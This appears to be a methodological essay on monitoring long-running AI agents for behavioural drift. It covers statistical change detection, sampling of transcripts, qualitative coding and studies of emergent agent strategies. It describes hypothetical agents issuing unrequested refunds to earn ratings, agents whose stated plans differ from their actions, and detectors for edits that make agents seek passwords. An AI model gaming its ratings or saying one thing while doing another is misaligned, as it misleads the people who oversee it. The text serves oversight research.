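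Reset copies control for changes in the model and the scaffold, but changes in the surroundings need a different control. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) shows how to build one. The test adapts a classic psychology task in which people sort cards by a rule they have to infer, and the examiner changes the rule without warning. In the adapted version, an agent schedules meetings using three groups of tools that do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and the others return a bare failure message. At certain points, the test changes which group works without telling the agent.

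A run lasts 90 turns. The first change comes after turn 15. After turn 40, Ye saves the session and resumes it in three versions: the working group changes back to one that worked earlier, or to one that has never worked before, or it doesn't change at all. The two changed versions split in three again after turn 65. Because the versions share everything up to the split, a consistent difference between them must come from the change. (The change after turn 15 has no such control, since it happens before any split.) Ye ran this 16 times with each of four models. The share of turns on which the agent completed its task shows what the control adds:

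| Model | No change after turn 40 | Change to a group that had never worked | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 41 |

Gemini succeeded on 39% of turns with the change and 80% in the control, where nothing changed, so the change accounts for a drop of 41 points. Without the control, the change would appear to account for all 61 points below a perfect score.

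The choice of measure matters just as much. Ye also calculated a score called set-shifting accuracy. If s₁ is the share of calls that go to the working group after the first change, s₂ the share after the next, and so on, then the score is

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

for a run with K changes. (In a control version, where the working group stays the same, the split still counts as a change.) After the change to a group that had never worked, GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 and Gemini 0.15, although GPT-5.5 completed more than twice as many turns. GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with the others, which wasted calls but got the job done. Gemini often left the working group out. Anyone who recorded only Φ would have thought the two models equally bad at adapting.

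The agents had no memory beyond the session, and no run was long enough to trigger compaction, so the results cover only the effect of the growing record. The setting is also simpler than real work, where tools tend to fail some of the time rather than every time. Ye searched the written reasoning of two models for signs that they recognised a test, and found explicit mentions in none of 35,095 passages from DeepSeek and 37 of 44,240 from MiMo. A model might recognise a test without writing so, but the check takes little effort and other studies could copy it. The twelve-week team could also copy the branching. If it plans to change the refund policy in week six, it can save all eight instances beforehand and continue each one both with and without the new policy.

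### What to record, and when

The team needs the full transcripts, each with its date and the versions of the model and scaffold. It also needs every version of the files that guide the agent. These include memory files, skill files with instructions for particular kinds of task, and configuration files that set out the agent's identity and limits. Operators and agents edit these files, and attackers may too.

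In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) try to measure what such an edit does to a trait, in their case the tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords. They use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They subtract the list for the old version of a file from the list for the new one, which gives the direction of the edit, d. From examples that people have labelled, they learn another direction, w, that corresponds to more data-seeking. The score of a new edit is

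d · w + b

where the dot measures how closely the two directions agree and b is a constant. A positive score means that the edit made the file more data-seeking.

They tested the method on 68 edits to publicly available skill files, and it correctly identified whether the edit increased or decreased data-seeking in 91.2% of cases. Simple keyword rules managed 63.2%. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right when they just asked it the same question. The case for their method is that it is fast and always gives the same edit the same score, so it could check every update to a large number of agents. The team also ran it on their own engineering assistant, where the highest score went to a skill that had gained the ability to set up and log in to remote machines.

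That is worth flagging, but the evidence is limited. Leshin and colleagues created the 68 edits themselves and made them clearly better or worse, whereas an agent's own edits may be much subtler. They tested only one trait and only skill files, although they expect the method to work for memory and configuration files. The score also measures the instructions in a file, which the agent may not follow. In the twelve-week study, a high score would be a good reason to run the battery again that day.

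Extra measurements of this kind should supplement the fixed schedule, never replace it. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents rewrite documents about their own identity. The paper reports that an earlier pilot did not consistently save these documents at fixed intervals or at the end, so the pilot's record mainly covers moments when an agent revised its document. Such a record over-represents change, because an agent that leaves its document alone for a month hardly appears in it.

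The controls planned for *MicroVerse* also include a version in which agents reflect on who they are now without seeing their original profile. Comparing themselves with that profile may prompt agents to invent a difference. A weekly question such as "How have you changed since last week?" could have the same effect.

### Asking the agent and watching it

Asking each instance how strictly it applies the policy would take much less compute than running 400 forks, but the trading experiments showed that an agent's words can differ from its actions. Questionnaires have the same weakness, even when the answers are stable. *The Personality Illusion* found that the traits models report on personality questionnaires do not reliably predict what they do. One possible explanation was that those questionnaires describe people and fit models badly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument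 Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, tested this by building a questionnaire around things that language models do, with 300 items on 12 proposed dimensions of behaviour. The answers from 25 models still didn't predict behaviour. An agent's answers to a weekly questionnaire could therefore stay the same while it started granting far too many refunds.

Questionnaires can still be useful for studying how an agent describes itself, as long as researchers know how much the answers vary when nothing has happened to the agent. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) measured this by giving simulated characters a personality questionnaire twice with nothing in between. Across eight models, the answers moved by between 0.025 and 0.080 units on average, compared with 0.100 to 0.237 after a life event that the character had reflected on. The twelve-week team should likewise run its battery at least twice before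 the agents start work.

Users' reports have a similar weakness. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, people rated Lita, an AI companion that had been running for about a month. "Was consistent over time" was among the highest-rated items, at 72.2%. That rating measures how consistent Lita seemed to people, but checking whether it was consistent requires the logs. The logs may also contain things that nobody thinks to report. *RealCompanion* (2026) collected ten people's conversations with an AI companion and found that the companion had started the exchange on 217 of 430 participant-days. Its researchers doubt that a survey would have revealed this.

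### Which records to read

Eight agents working for twelve weeks produce more text than anyone can read closely. Field biologists have the same problem with a troop of baboons, which does more than an observer can record. In *Observational Study of Behavior* (1974), Jeanne Altmann, who studied baboons in Kenya, compared ways of choosing what to watch. Her rules can be applied to transcripts with few changes.

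In focal sampling, an observer follows one individual for a set period and writes down everything it does. For the shop study, this means picking one instance and reading a whole day of its work. This preserves the order of events, but the chosen instance may be unusual. The team should choose the instance and the day at random, or it will tend to pick agents it already finds interesting.

Scan sampling means noting what every individual is doing at fixed times. A reader might look up what all eight agents were doing at noon each day. This gives a fair estimate of how they divide their time but tends to miss anything brief. An agent that spends an hour searching old complaints and two seconds issuing a refund will nearly always appear to be searching. Sampling every hundredth action instead of every noon would give a refund the same chance of selection as a search.

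Observers can also note whatever catches their eye, which Altmann called ad libitum sampling. People often first notice something new this way, but it is the most biased method because dramatic events and conspicuous individuals attract attention. A reader will note a rude message but miss a hundred polite, unjustified refunds, so counts from such notes reflect what the reader notices more than what the agents do. Transcripts, unlike live observations of baboons, let the team check earlier behaviour. Once a reader has noticed an unrequested refund, the team can count how many others appear in a random sample of earlier transcripts.

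Altmann also warned against recording only whether a behaviour occurred during an interval. People who monitor agents do this when they report the share of sessions with at least one violation. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step. About 10% of its ten-step sessions and 63% of its hundred-step sessions will contain a violation. If sessions get longer over the twelve weeks, the agent will seem to get worse even though it still breaks rules at the same rate per step.

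### The result after twelve weeks

Suppose the running instances score 80% on average at the start and 66% in week twelve, while the reset copies fall from 80% to 76%. The reset copies have no history, so their loss of 4 points must come from something all the agents share, such as an update to the model. The running instances lost 14 points, which leaves 10 that the team can attribute to accumulated state:

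(80 − 66) − (80 − 76) = 10

This subtraction assumes that the forks are complete copies, that both groups used the same model and scaffold on each test day, and that the probes and scoring stayed the same. Because there are so few instances, the team also needs a statistical test to tell whether the 10 points could be due to chance.

A less obvious assumption, which may be false, is that the shared change lowers every agent's score by the same 4 points, whatever the agent's history. Menon and colleagues found that some models that didn't drift by themselves continued the drift in a record they inherited, so an updated model might do worse with old notes than with an empty memory. If the original model is still available, the team can check by running it with the memories and records from week twelve. A score of 70% would mean the accumulated state alone lowers the score by 10 points. At 78%,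 the state alone would account for only 2 points, and the other 8 would come from combining the new model with the old history.

"Accumulated state" includes the notes in memory, the record of past actions and the length of the text that the model has to read. Adding neutral text of the same length to a reset copy would show how much length contributes, as Arike and colleagues did with a repeated token. Deleting the notes from some forks and the record of past actions from others would help separate the effects of those two.

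Finally, the average of 66% may not describe any of the eight agents. Six could have scored 76%, like the reset copies, while the other two fell to 36%. In that case, the team should first read those two agents' transcripts, starting from the last week in which their scores were normal.

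## How can a real shift be told from chance variation?

An agent that hasn't changed will score differently from week to week, because the model draws its answers partly at random. Suppose an unchanged agent breaks the refund policy on 4% of probes. On a weekly battery of 50 probes, it will average two violations, but it will have none in about 13% of weeks and four or more in about 14%. A rise from none to four is therefore weak evidence of a change. Standard tests can measure how weak, but they assume that answers are independent and that the analyst tests only once, and a weekly study of eight agents breaks both assumptions.

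### Fifty answers from one agent

Statisticians measure how alike the answers from one instance are with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from differences between instances. If ρ is 1, all answers from an instance are the same, and 50 probes reveal no more than one. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, described the cost of such clustering in 1965. With m answers per instance, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

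1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 probes and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the 400 weekly answers in the shop study carry about as much information as 116 independent ones. If the average score fell from 80% to 73%, a test that assumes independent answers would give about a 2% probability of a difference this large arising by chance. Including the design effect raises that probability to about 21%.

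Researchers have to estimate ρ from their own data, and it can be much larger than 0.05. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, ran 120 prompts five times on each of four models. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Reports often don't give readers enough information to make this correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore work out how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

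The shop team can avoid estimating ρ by calculating a single change in score for each instance between two dates, then testing those eight changes. Each instance is then its own baseline, and the difficulty of the probes cancels out. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight scores would fall by chance in one study out of 256, on average.

Scores from successive weeks are also correlated. A bad note an agent writes in week five can lower all its later scores, so seven low scores in a row may reflect one event.

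### Finding when the rate changed

Comparing week twelve with week one ignores the ten weeks in between. Change-point detection uses the whole series to decide whether the process behind it changed, and when. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The analyst chooses two rates in advance: p₀, the normal rate of some behaviour, and p₁, a rate high enough to matter. After each batch of n probes with k occurrences, the score becomes

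S = max(0, previous S + k ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − k) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)))

An occurrence raises the score because it is more likely at the higher rate, and every other probe lowers it a little. With p₀ at 4% and p₁ at 12%, an occurrence adds 1.10 and any other probe subtracts 0.087. Here is how five invented weeks of 50 probes would go, with an alarm when the score passes 5:

| Week | Occurrences | Added before the floor at zero | Score S |
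|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1 | −3.16 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +2.76 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 6 | +2.76 | 5.53 (alarm) |

Without the floor, ten quiet weeks with two occurrences each would take the score down to −19.8. The agent could then break the policy three times as often as before for seven weeks, and the score would still be negative. The floor also helps date the change. The usual estimate is the last time the score was zero, a rule described in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), a paper on hidden attacks inside prompts. In the table that is week three, so the team should start with the transcripts that led up to the week-four test.

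A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to cross. If the batches are independent and the normal rate really is 4%, the probability of a false alarm within N batches is at most N × e^(−h), where h is the threshold. For twelve weekly batches, this bound is 8% with a threshold of 5 and 0.4% with a threshold of 8. If the behaviour occurs six times a week, the higher threshold delays the alarm from the second week to the third.

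Correlated probes make these figures far too optimistic. When probes are independent, 1.4% of batches from an unchanged agent contain six or more occurrences. With a ρ of 0.05, about 10% do under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated yes-or-no answers. The team therefore has to recalibrate the threshold on unchanged agents or on simulated data with the same correlation. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) monitors a language model's decisions with CUSUM and two other detectors. It sets every alarm level by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams raise an alarm.

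Detectors can still perform poorly after calibration. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested several on 100-turn dialogues in which a model tracked something like a budget or a warehouse's stock. Every turn had a known right answer, and in some dialogues the questions became harder at scheduled points. When the model received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, CUSUM on recent accuracy detected the scheduled change in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. This detector couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A version without that delay, which Şenol added after seeing the results, detected the change in 14 of 18 dialogues for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged Llama dialogues.

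When the model had to rely on the full conversation instead, there was no stable baseline. Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns, even in the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour, where the questions never got harder. An agent that changes most in its first days of work would cause the same problem, which is another reason to run the battery before the agent starts work.

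One dialogue also contains too little data to reliably detect small drops in accuracy. In Şenol's simulations, a single dialogue gave an 80% chance of detection within 33 turns only if accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points from a starting level of 80%. Pooling six dialogues at each turn reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10.

Once a study is over, analysts can also search the complete record for the dates that best divide it. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for groups of agents. It treats each date it finds as a candidate, and would call it a real transition only if a second measure also changed. This rule is sensible because a search over many dates will often find one that looks convincing by chance.

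### Looking every week

Suppose the team runs an ordinary test each week instead of using CUSUM, and raises an alarm whenever a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Over twelve independent tests, an unchanged agent has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The chance is lower if the weekly tests share data, but still well above 5%.

Repeating a test after every observation can produce many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitored a judge model by having it repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. A common test, rerun after each new score, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams of scores with no real change in one dataset and 67% in another. In the first dataset, the test also raised an alarm too early, before the change had happened, in 16 of 60 runs with a real change.

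Tests that allow repeated looks at the data usually rest on testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that, in that case, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An analyst who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they look.

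The probes from the CUSUM example can serve as bets. A week with six occurrences multiplies the gambler's wealth by e^2.76, or about 15.9, and a week with two multiplies it by 0.14. Two weeks with six occurrences each take the wealth from 1 to about 251, well above 20. The logarithm of this wealth is the CUSUM score without the floor. Because CUSUM keeps restarting from zero, it reacts quickly after a long quiet period but will eventually raise a false alarm. The betting test will probably never raise one, but it can react very slowly if the change comes late.

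On the same streams, Li's betting test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged cases. It detected 97% of real changes in the first dataset and between 83% and 100% in the second, depending on the type of change. A carefully calibrated method related to CUSUM had false alarm rates of 8% and 3% on the two datasets, but it detected the subtlest change, a switch from one Gemini model to another, in only 8% and 40% of runs. These results show that the common practice of rerunning an ordinary test is unusable. They don't settle which of the other two methods is better in general, because Li designed the betting test and compared it with only one calibrated alternative.

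Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to help a regulator check whether the model behind an API still behaves like the version that passed inspection. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ, then bets on the next batch. The team trained three open models further to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, while false alarms stayed below 5%. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores differences too small to matter.

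### Many behaviours at once

If a team monitors 20 independent behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% allowed for each behaviour by 20. In the betting test, this raises the alarm level for each behaviour from 20 to 400. At six occurrences a week, the gambler's total passes 20 in the second week and 400 in the third, so the correction delays the alarm by a week. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and some may be missed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30 days of monitoring for machine-learning systems, found that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made detectors less sensitive.

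Combining everything into one score would avoid the correction, but it can hide the change. Li also simulated a product whose quality declined on one criterion for one topic. A monitor that averaged over all the topics missed the decline at all three sampling rates, while separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same rates.

Şenol's results seem to favour pooling, but the pooled dialogues all changed at the same turn. The shop team can pool its eight instances to look for the effect of a model update, because the update reaches all of them on the same day. If the agents go wrong in different weeks, the pooled score will miss the changes or blur them together, as the average did in Chen's compaction test.

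### Changes in the mix of actions

An agent can change how it works without taking any forbidden action more often. Suppose 40% of an agent's actions in week one are policy look-ups and 10% are searches of old complaints. By week twelve, the figures are 20% and 30%, while refunds and all other actions are as frequent as before. The agent now relies more on precedent and less on the policy, but a count of refunds would miss the change.

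Measures of distance between distributions pick this up. The simplest is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

½ × (|0.40 − 0.20| + |0.10 − 0.30|) = 0.20

A total variation of 0.20 means that 20% of the actions have moved to another category. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.25 in this example, compares each distribution with the average of the two and gives more weight to a category that was empty before. If the agent had never searched old complaints in week one and the same 20% had moved into that category, total variation would still be 0.20, but the Jensen–Shannon distance would be 0.35. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance for this reason. For numerical scores, such as the length or toxicity of answers, researchers use measures including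 the Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

Two samples of the same behaviour almost always differ slightly, so the distance between them is usually positive even when nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large a distance chance would produce. For the shop study, the team swaps the labels "week one" and "week twelve" within some of the instances and recalculates the distance. Eight instances allow 256 combinations of swaps. If few of them give a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The team has to swap the labels for a whole instance at a time, because shuffling the labels of single actions would treat those actions as independent.

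*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a permutation test to check whether two APIs serve the same model. The method sends both APIs the same prompt many times, requests a single token each time, and compares the average log-probabilities that each assigns to the possible tokens. Running this test on one API at two dates would be a cheap way to check whether the provider has changed the model during a study.

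Measuring the distance between distributions of actions can also give early warning. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulated agents whose harmless actions shifted before their prohibited actions became common. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor of the whole distribution warned a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. The researchers built that order into the simulation, so the result shows how much earlier such a monitor can warn if harmless changes come first, but not how often they do.

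But the measures also react to harmless changes. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) altered the surroundings of programs that AI agents had written, in tasks that included two arcade games and a simulated cloud service. A general monitor learned the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs. It missed at most 18% of the failures in those three settings, but raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the program coped with the change. Choosing a baseline is a related problem for agents with memory. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in simulations that a fixed baseline flags ordinary learning as a fault, while a baseline that moves with recent behaviour can miss harmful change that happens slowly enough.

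### Behaviours too rare to see

Some behaviours matter even if they happen once in a thousand episodes, and a study may never see them. If a behaviour has probability p in each independent episode, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n clean episodes, the bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three, so 300 clean episodes give a bound of about 1%. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,000 to lower the bound to one in a thousand.

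Correlation also weakens the evidence when a behaviour never appears. If none of the 400 weekly probes in the shop study showed some behaviour, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.75% on its rate. With an effective sample of 116, the bound is closer to 2.5%, though Kaur treats using the effective sample this way as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. If the behaviour depends on an agent's history, only the eight agents count as independent trials, and the bound rises to 31% if none of them shows it. Similarly, a tester who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous reply has run only one trial.

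The formula also limits what researchers can claim about their detectors. For each model, Şenol had only two pooled streams without a scheduled change. Even if the detector raises no alarm on either, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%. With no alarms on twelve such streams, the rate could still be as high as 22%.

These bounds apply only to the kind of episode the researchers sampled. Watching an agent serve three hundred polite customers doesn't show how often it gives in to threats. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a rare behaviour, rather than waiting for the behaviour to occur, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast it.

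### Behaviour without a category

Every method so far starts from a count or a score, so, like a behavioural profile, it covers only what somebody thought to record. In one of the tasks that Cao and colleagues studied, a program compiled a daily report from several apps. The general monitor missed 61% of the failures in this task because the changes affected formats, identities and nested data that it didn't record, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. Şenol found a similar problem with measures of answer quality. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over a long dialogue, its repeated answers became more alike, and their stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which on its own would have suggested that the model was improving.

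The unrequested refunds in the shop could go undetected in the same way. If the team sorts refunds only by whether the policy allows them, an allowed refund that the customer never asked for counts as correct. If the team includes a category for "other" actions, a distance measure might show that category growing from 2% to 9% of the total, but somebody would have to read those actions to find out what the agent was doing.

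## How does close reading find strategies that nobody defined in advance?

When the shop team's "other" category grows, somebody has to read the actions in it without knowing what to look for. Social scientists have long had the same problem with interviews and field notes. Many use grounded theory, a method that Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967, in which readers build their categories from the records instead of starting with a list. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that the method suits the study of AI agents because the agents' tasks are often unfamiliar and a ready-made list has no place for unexpected behaviour.

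### From notes to a codebook

The reader starts with a varied sample of transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends including transcripts of different lengths and with different scores, runs that ended in errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut. The shop team's sample should cover all eight instances and several weeks. Hiding the dates helps, because a reader who expects the agents to get worse will tend to see decline in the later records.

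The next step is to take notes. For *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how agents fail, annotators read each run step by step. Whenever something went wrong, they wrote down the step number, a short concrete description and a reason. Qualitative researchers call the description an open code. "Issues refund" would be a poor code because it only repeats the log, and so would "too generous", because it judges the behaviour instead of describing it. "Offers refund before customer asks" is better because another reader could look for the same thing. The shop team has to take notes on successful episodes too, since the behaviour it wants to find may be how its agents are closing complaints and earning good ratings.

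After about twenty transcripts, the reader groups the open codes into categories, a step called axial coding. Unrequested refunds, unprompted vouchers and delivery fees waived over trivial complaints might all go under "unrequested compensation". The reader also notes how categories are related, for example that unrequested compensation often follows a search of old complaints. With each new batch, the reader compares its incidents with those already in a category, and splits, merges or redefines categories that no longer fit. In the last step, theoretical coding, the reader arranges the categories into an account of what is going on.

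The written definitions form the codebook. The entry for unrequested compensation might cover any money, credit or waived fee that the customer hasn't asked for, except where the policy requires the agent to offer it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares writing such definitions to a funnel. The reader begins with a very general question and adds conditions as confusing cases turn up, until the definition is precise enough to decide whether a case belongs.

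At that point the team freezes the definitions and codes every transcript again, including the first ones it read. This matters a great deal when the records have dates. If the shop's reader first notices unrequested refunds in week nine and never goes back to week two, the behaviour will seem to have started in week nine. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a manual reading of 900 transcripts, one model after another, that included checking whether patterns first noticed in a later model also occurred in the earlier ones.

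The reader should also search for counterexamples. Suppose the agent seems to give refunds to protect its ratings. If that explanation is right, the agent should give few unrequested refunds to customers who had no chance to leave a rating. Several refunds of that kind would count against the explanation, and the team may have to change or drop it.

The team needs the whole record to date the first occurrence, because the earliest case in a sample shows only that the behaviour had begun by then. Refunds are easy to trace, because a program can list every one and a reader can check whether the customer had asked for it. Verbal behaviour is harder to trace. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed many because models refuse in varied language. A sample is enough to estimate how often a behaviour recurs, but it should be a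 new random one, because the transcripts that suggested the category probably contain more cases of it than usual.

The reader stops when new records no longer add categories, a point grounded theorists call saturation. Lu and colleagues stop after two consecutive rounds in which the number of new categories stays below a set threshold. A reader who stops there can easily miss rare behaviour. A strategy that appears in 1% of episodes has a 67% chance of being absent from two rounds of twenty episodes each. A long-running agent may also do something new next month, so the team has to reopen the codebook for each new period.

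### When an odd action counts as a strategy

One unrequested refund is weak evidence of a strategy, because an agent handling thousands of complaints will do many odd things once. The action has to recur, preferably with different customers and in separate sessions, because within one session the agent may be copying what it did a few steps earlier.

Mistakes also recur. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* describes a model that repeatedly confused columns with similar names. This is an error rather than a strategy because it achieves nothing for the agent, whereas unrequested refunds earn it high ratings. "Goal" here means what the action reliably brings about in the situation, whether or not the agent wants it. The agent's statements about its plans are weak evidence. Lu and colleagues describe runs in which agents announced a change of plan and never carried it out.

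The best evidence comes from changing the circumstances. The team can fork the instance and tell some of the forks that customers can no longer leave ratings. If refunds become rarer, they probably depend on the ratings. If they continue at the same rate, they may have become a fixed routine that the agent copies from its memory. That is still a problem for the shop, but it has a different cause. Cherep and colleagues propose a similar test for service agents, which varies the difficulty of the complaint and measures how long the agent engages with the customer. An agent that responds to every complaint the same way, for instance with an immediate refund, is probably following a script.

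### Hide-and-seek

Some well-known unforeseen strategies in AI come from an OpenAI experiment. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes simulated agents trained to play hide-and-seek among boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The seekers scored −1 while all the hiders were hidden and +1 otherwise, and the hiders scored the opposite. At the start of each game, the seekers had to wait while the hiders prepared. The agents got no direct reward for handling objects or exploring (OpenAI, *Emergent tool use*).

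At first, the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push ramps up to the shelters and climb in. After only another 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building anything.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left, but two more strategies followed. After 380 million games in total, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing on top of the box and riding it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground, and a box in its grip moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

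These behaviours meet all the tests for a strategy. They recurred over many games and improved the score, and most appeared after the other side had changed its play. The researchers could recognise them by watching games, and then tracked them with statistics on how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked. For example, if hiders start to lock ramps before the seekers can move, the number of ramps locked during the preparation phase goes up.

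These numbers would have been hard to interpret without the earlier observation. The total distance a ramp moved doesn't show whether a seeker pushed it towards a shelter or a hider dragged it away. The score reveals even less, because it can stay level while both sides improve. Baker and colleagues predicted that in larger environments qualitative observation "will become intractable", and proposed targeted tests of the agents' skills instead.

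The long gap before box surfing also shows how badly saturation can mislead. For about 270 million games after the hiders began to lock the ramps, no new strategy took hold. A reader who stopped after many quiet rounds would have closed the codebook with four strategies in it and missed the two that the designers had not foreseen. (These agents were in training the whole time, so they had much more opportunity to change than a deployed agent whose weights stay fixed.)

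### Agents with nothing to do

In hide-and-seek, the researchers knew what the agents were rewarded for. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task. Each agent had a persistent memory and could write to a human operator, who otherwise stayed silent. Its prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agent worked in cycles, and its final message in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run.

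The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven of them, including all those with GPT-5 and o3, the agents set themselves projects. One o3 agent began with ant colonies and devised a search algorithm that used "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes. It then wrote a program to test the algorithm and, because it couldn't run the program, looked for bugs by tracing through the code. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes. The agents in the other seven runs, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, philosophised about their own nature. No agent in any run asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session.

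Szeider derived the groups by examining the logs after the runs. The paper describes one run from each group cycle by cycle and lists typical vocabulary, such as "v0.1" and "requirements" for the project builders and "control conditions" for the self-experimenters. It doesn't describe a codebook or a second reader, and some runs could arguably belong to another group. For example, Szeider put an Opus 4.1 agent that conducted experiments on forgetting with the philosophers rather than the self-experimenters. Szeider also classed a Grok 4 agent that built a simulation of emotions as a project builder, while mentioning its "philosophical undertones".

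These choices affect the conclusions. Szeider describes Opus 4.1 as completely consistent, but if that one run moved to another group, only two of the model's three runs would match. Even three matching runs are weak evidence, because a model that philosophised 80% of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The evidence that the models differ is fairly convincing, since all six runs with two OpenAI models produced projects and none of the three with Opus 4.1 did. The evidence for the exact boundaries between the groups is much weaker.

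### Would another reader agree?

To check the coding, researchers usually have a second person code the same records independently. Suppose two coders look for unrequested compensation in 200 episodes. Both mark it present in 18 and absent in 170, and each marks it present in 6 others where the other coder does not. They agree on 188 episodes, or 94%.

This sounds better than it is, because two people who mark a rare behaviour at random will also agree most of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that corrects for this:

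κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. Each coder marked 24 of the 200 episodes, or 12%. If they had done so independently, both would mark an episode present with probability 0.12 × 0.12 and absent with probability 0.88 × 0.88, so p_e is 0.0144 + 0.7744 ≈ 0.789. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.72. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

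The same 94% can correspond to very different values of kappa:

| Both say present | Both say absent | Only one says present | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 94 | 12 | 50% | 0.88 |
| 18 | 170 | 12 | 79% | 0.72 |
| 0 | 188 | 12 | 94% | −0.03 |

In the bottom row, the coders agree on no cases of the behaviour. Close readers are often looking for something rare, so they should report kappa or at least the full counts. The counts also show how much the disagreement affects the estimated rate. Of the 200 episodes in the shop example, 18 were marked by both coders and 30 by at least one, so the estimated rate of unrequested compensation could be anywhere from 9% to 15%, depending on how the team resolves the disagreements. Kappa is uncertain too, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.87 if the episodes are independent.

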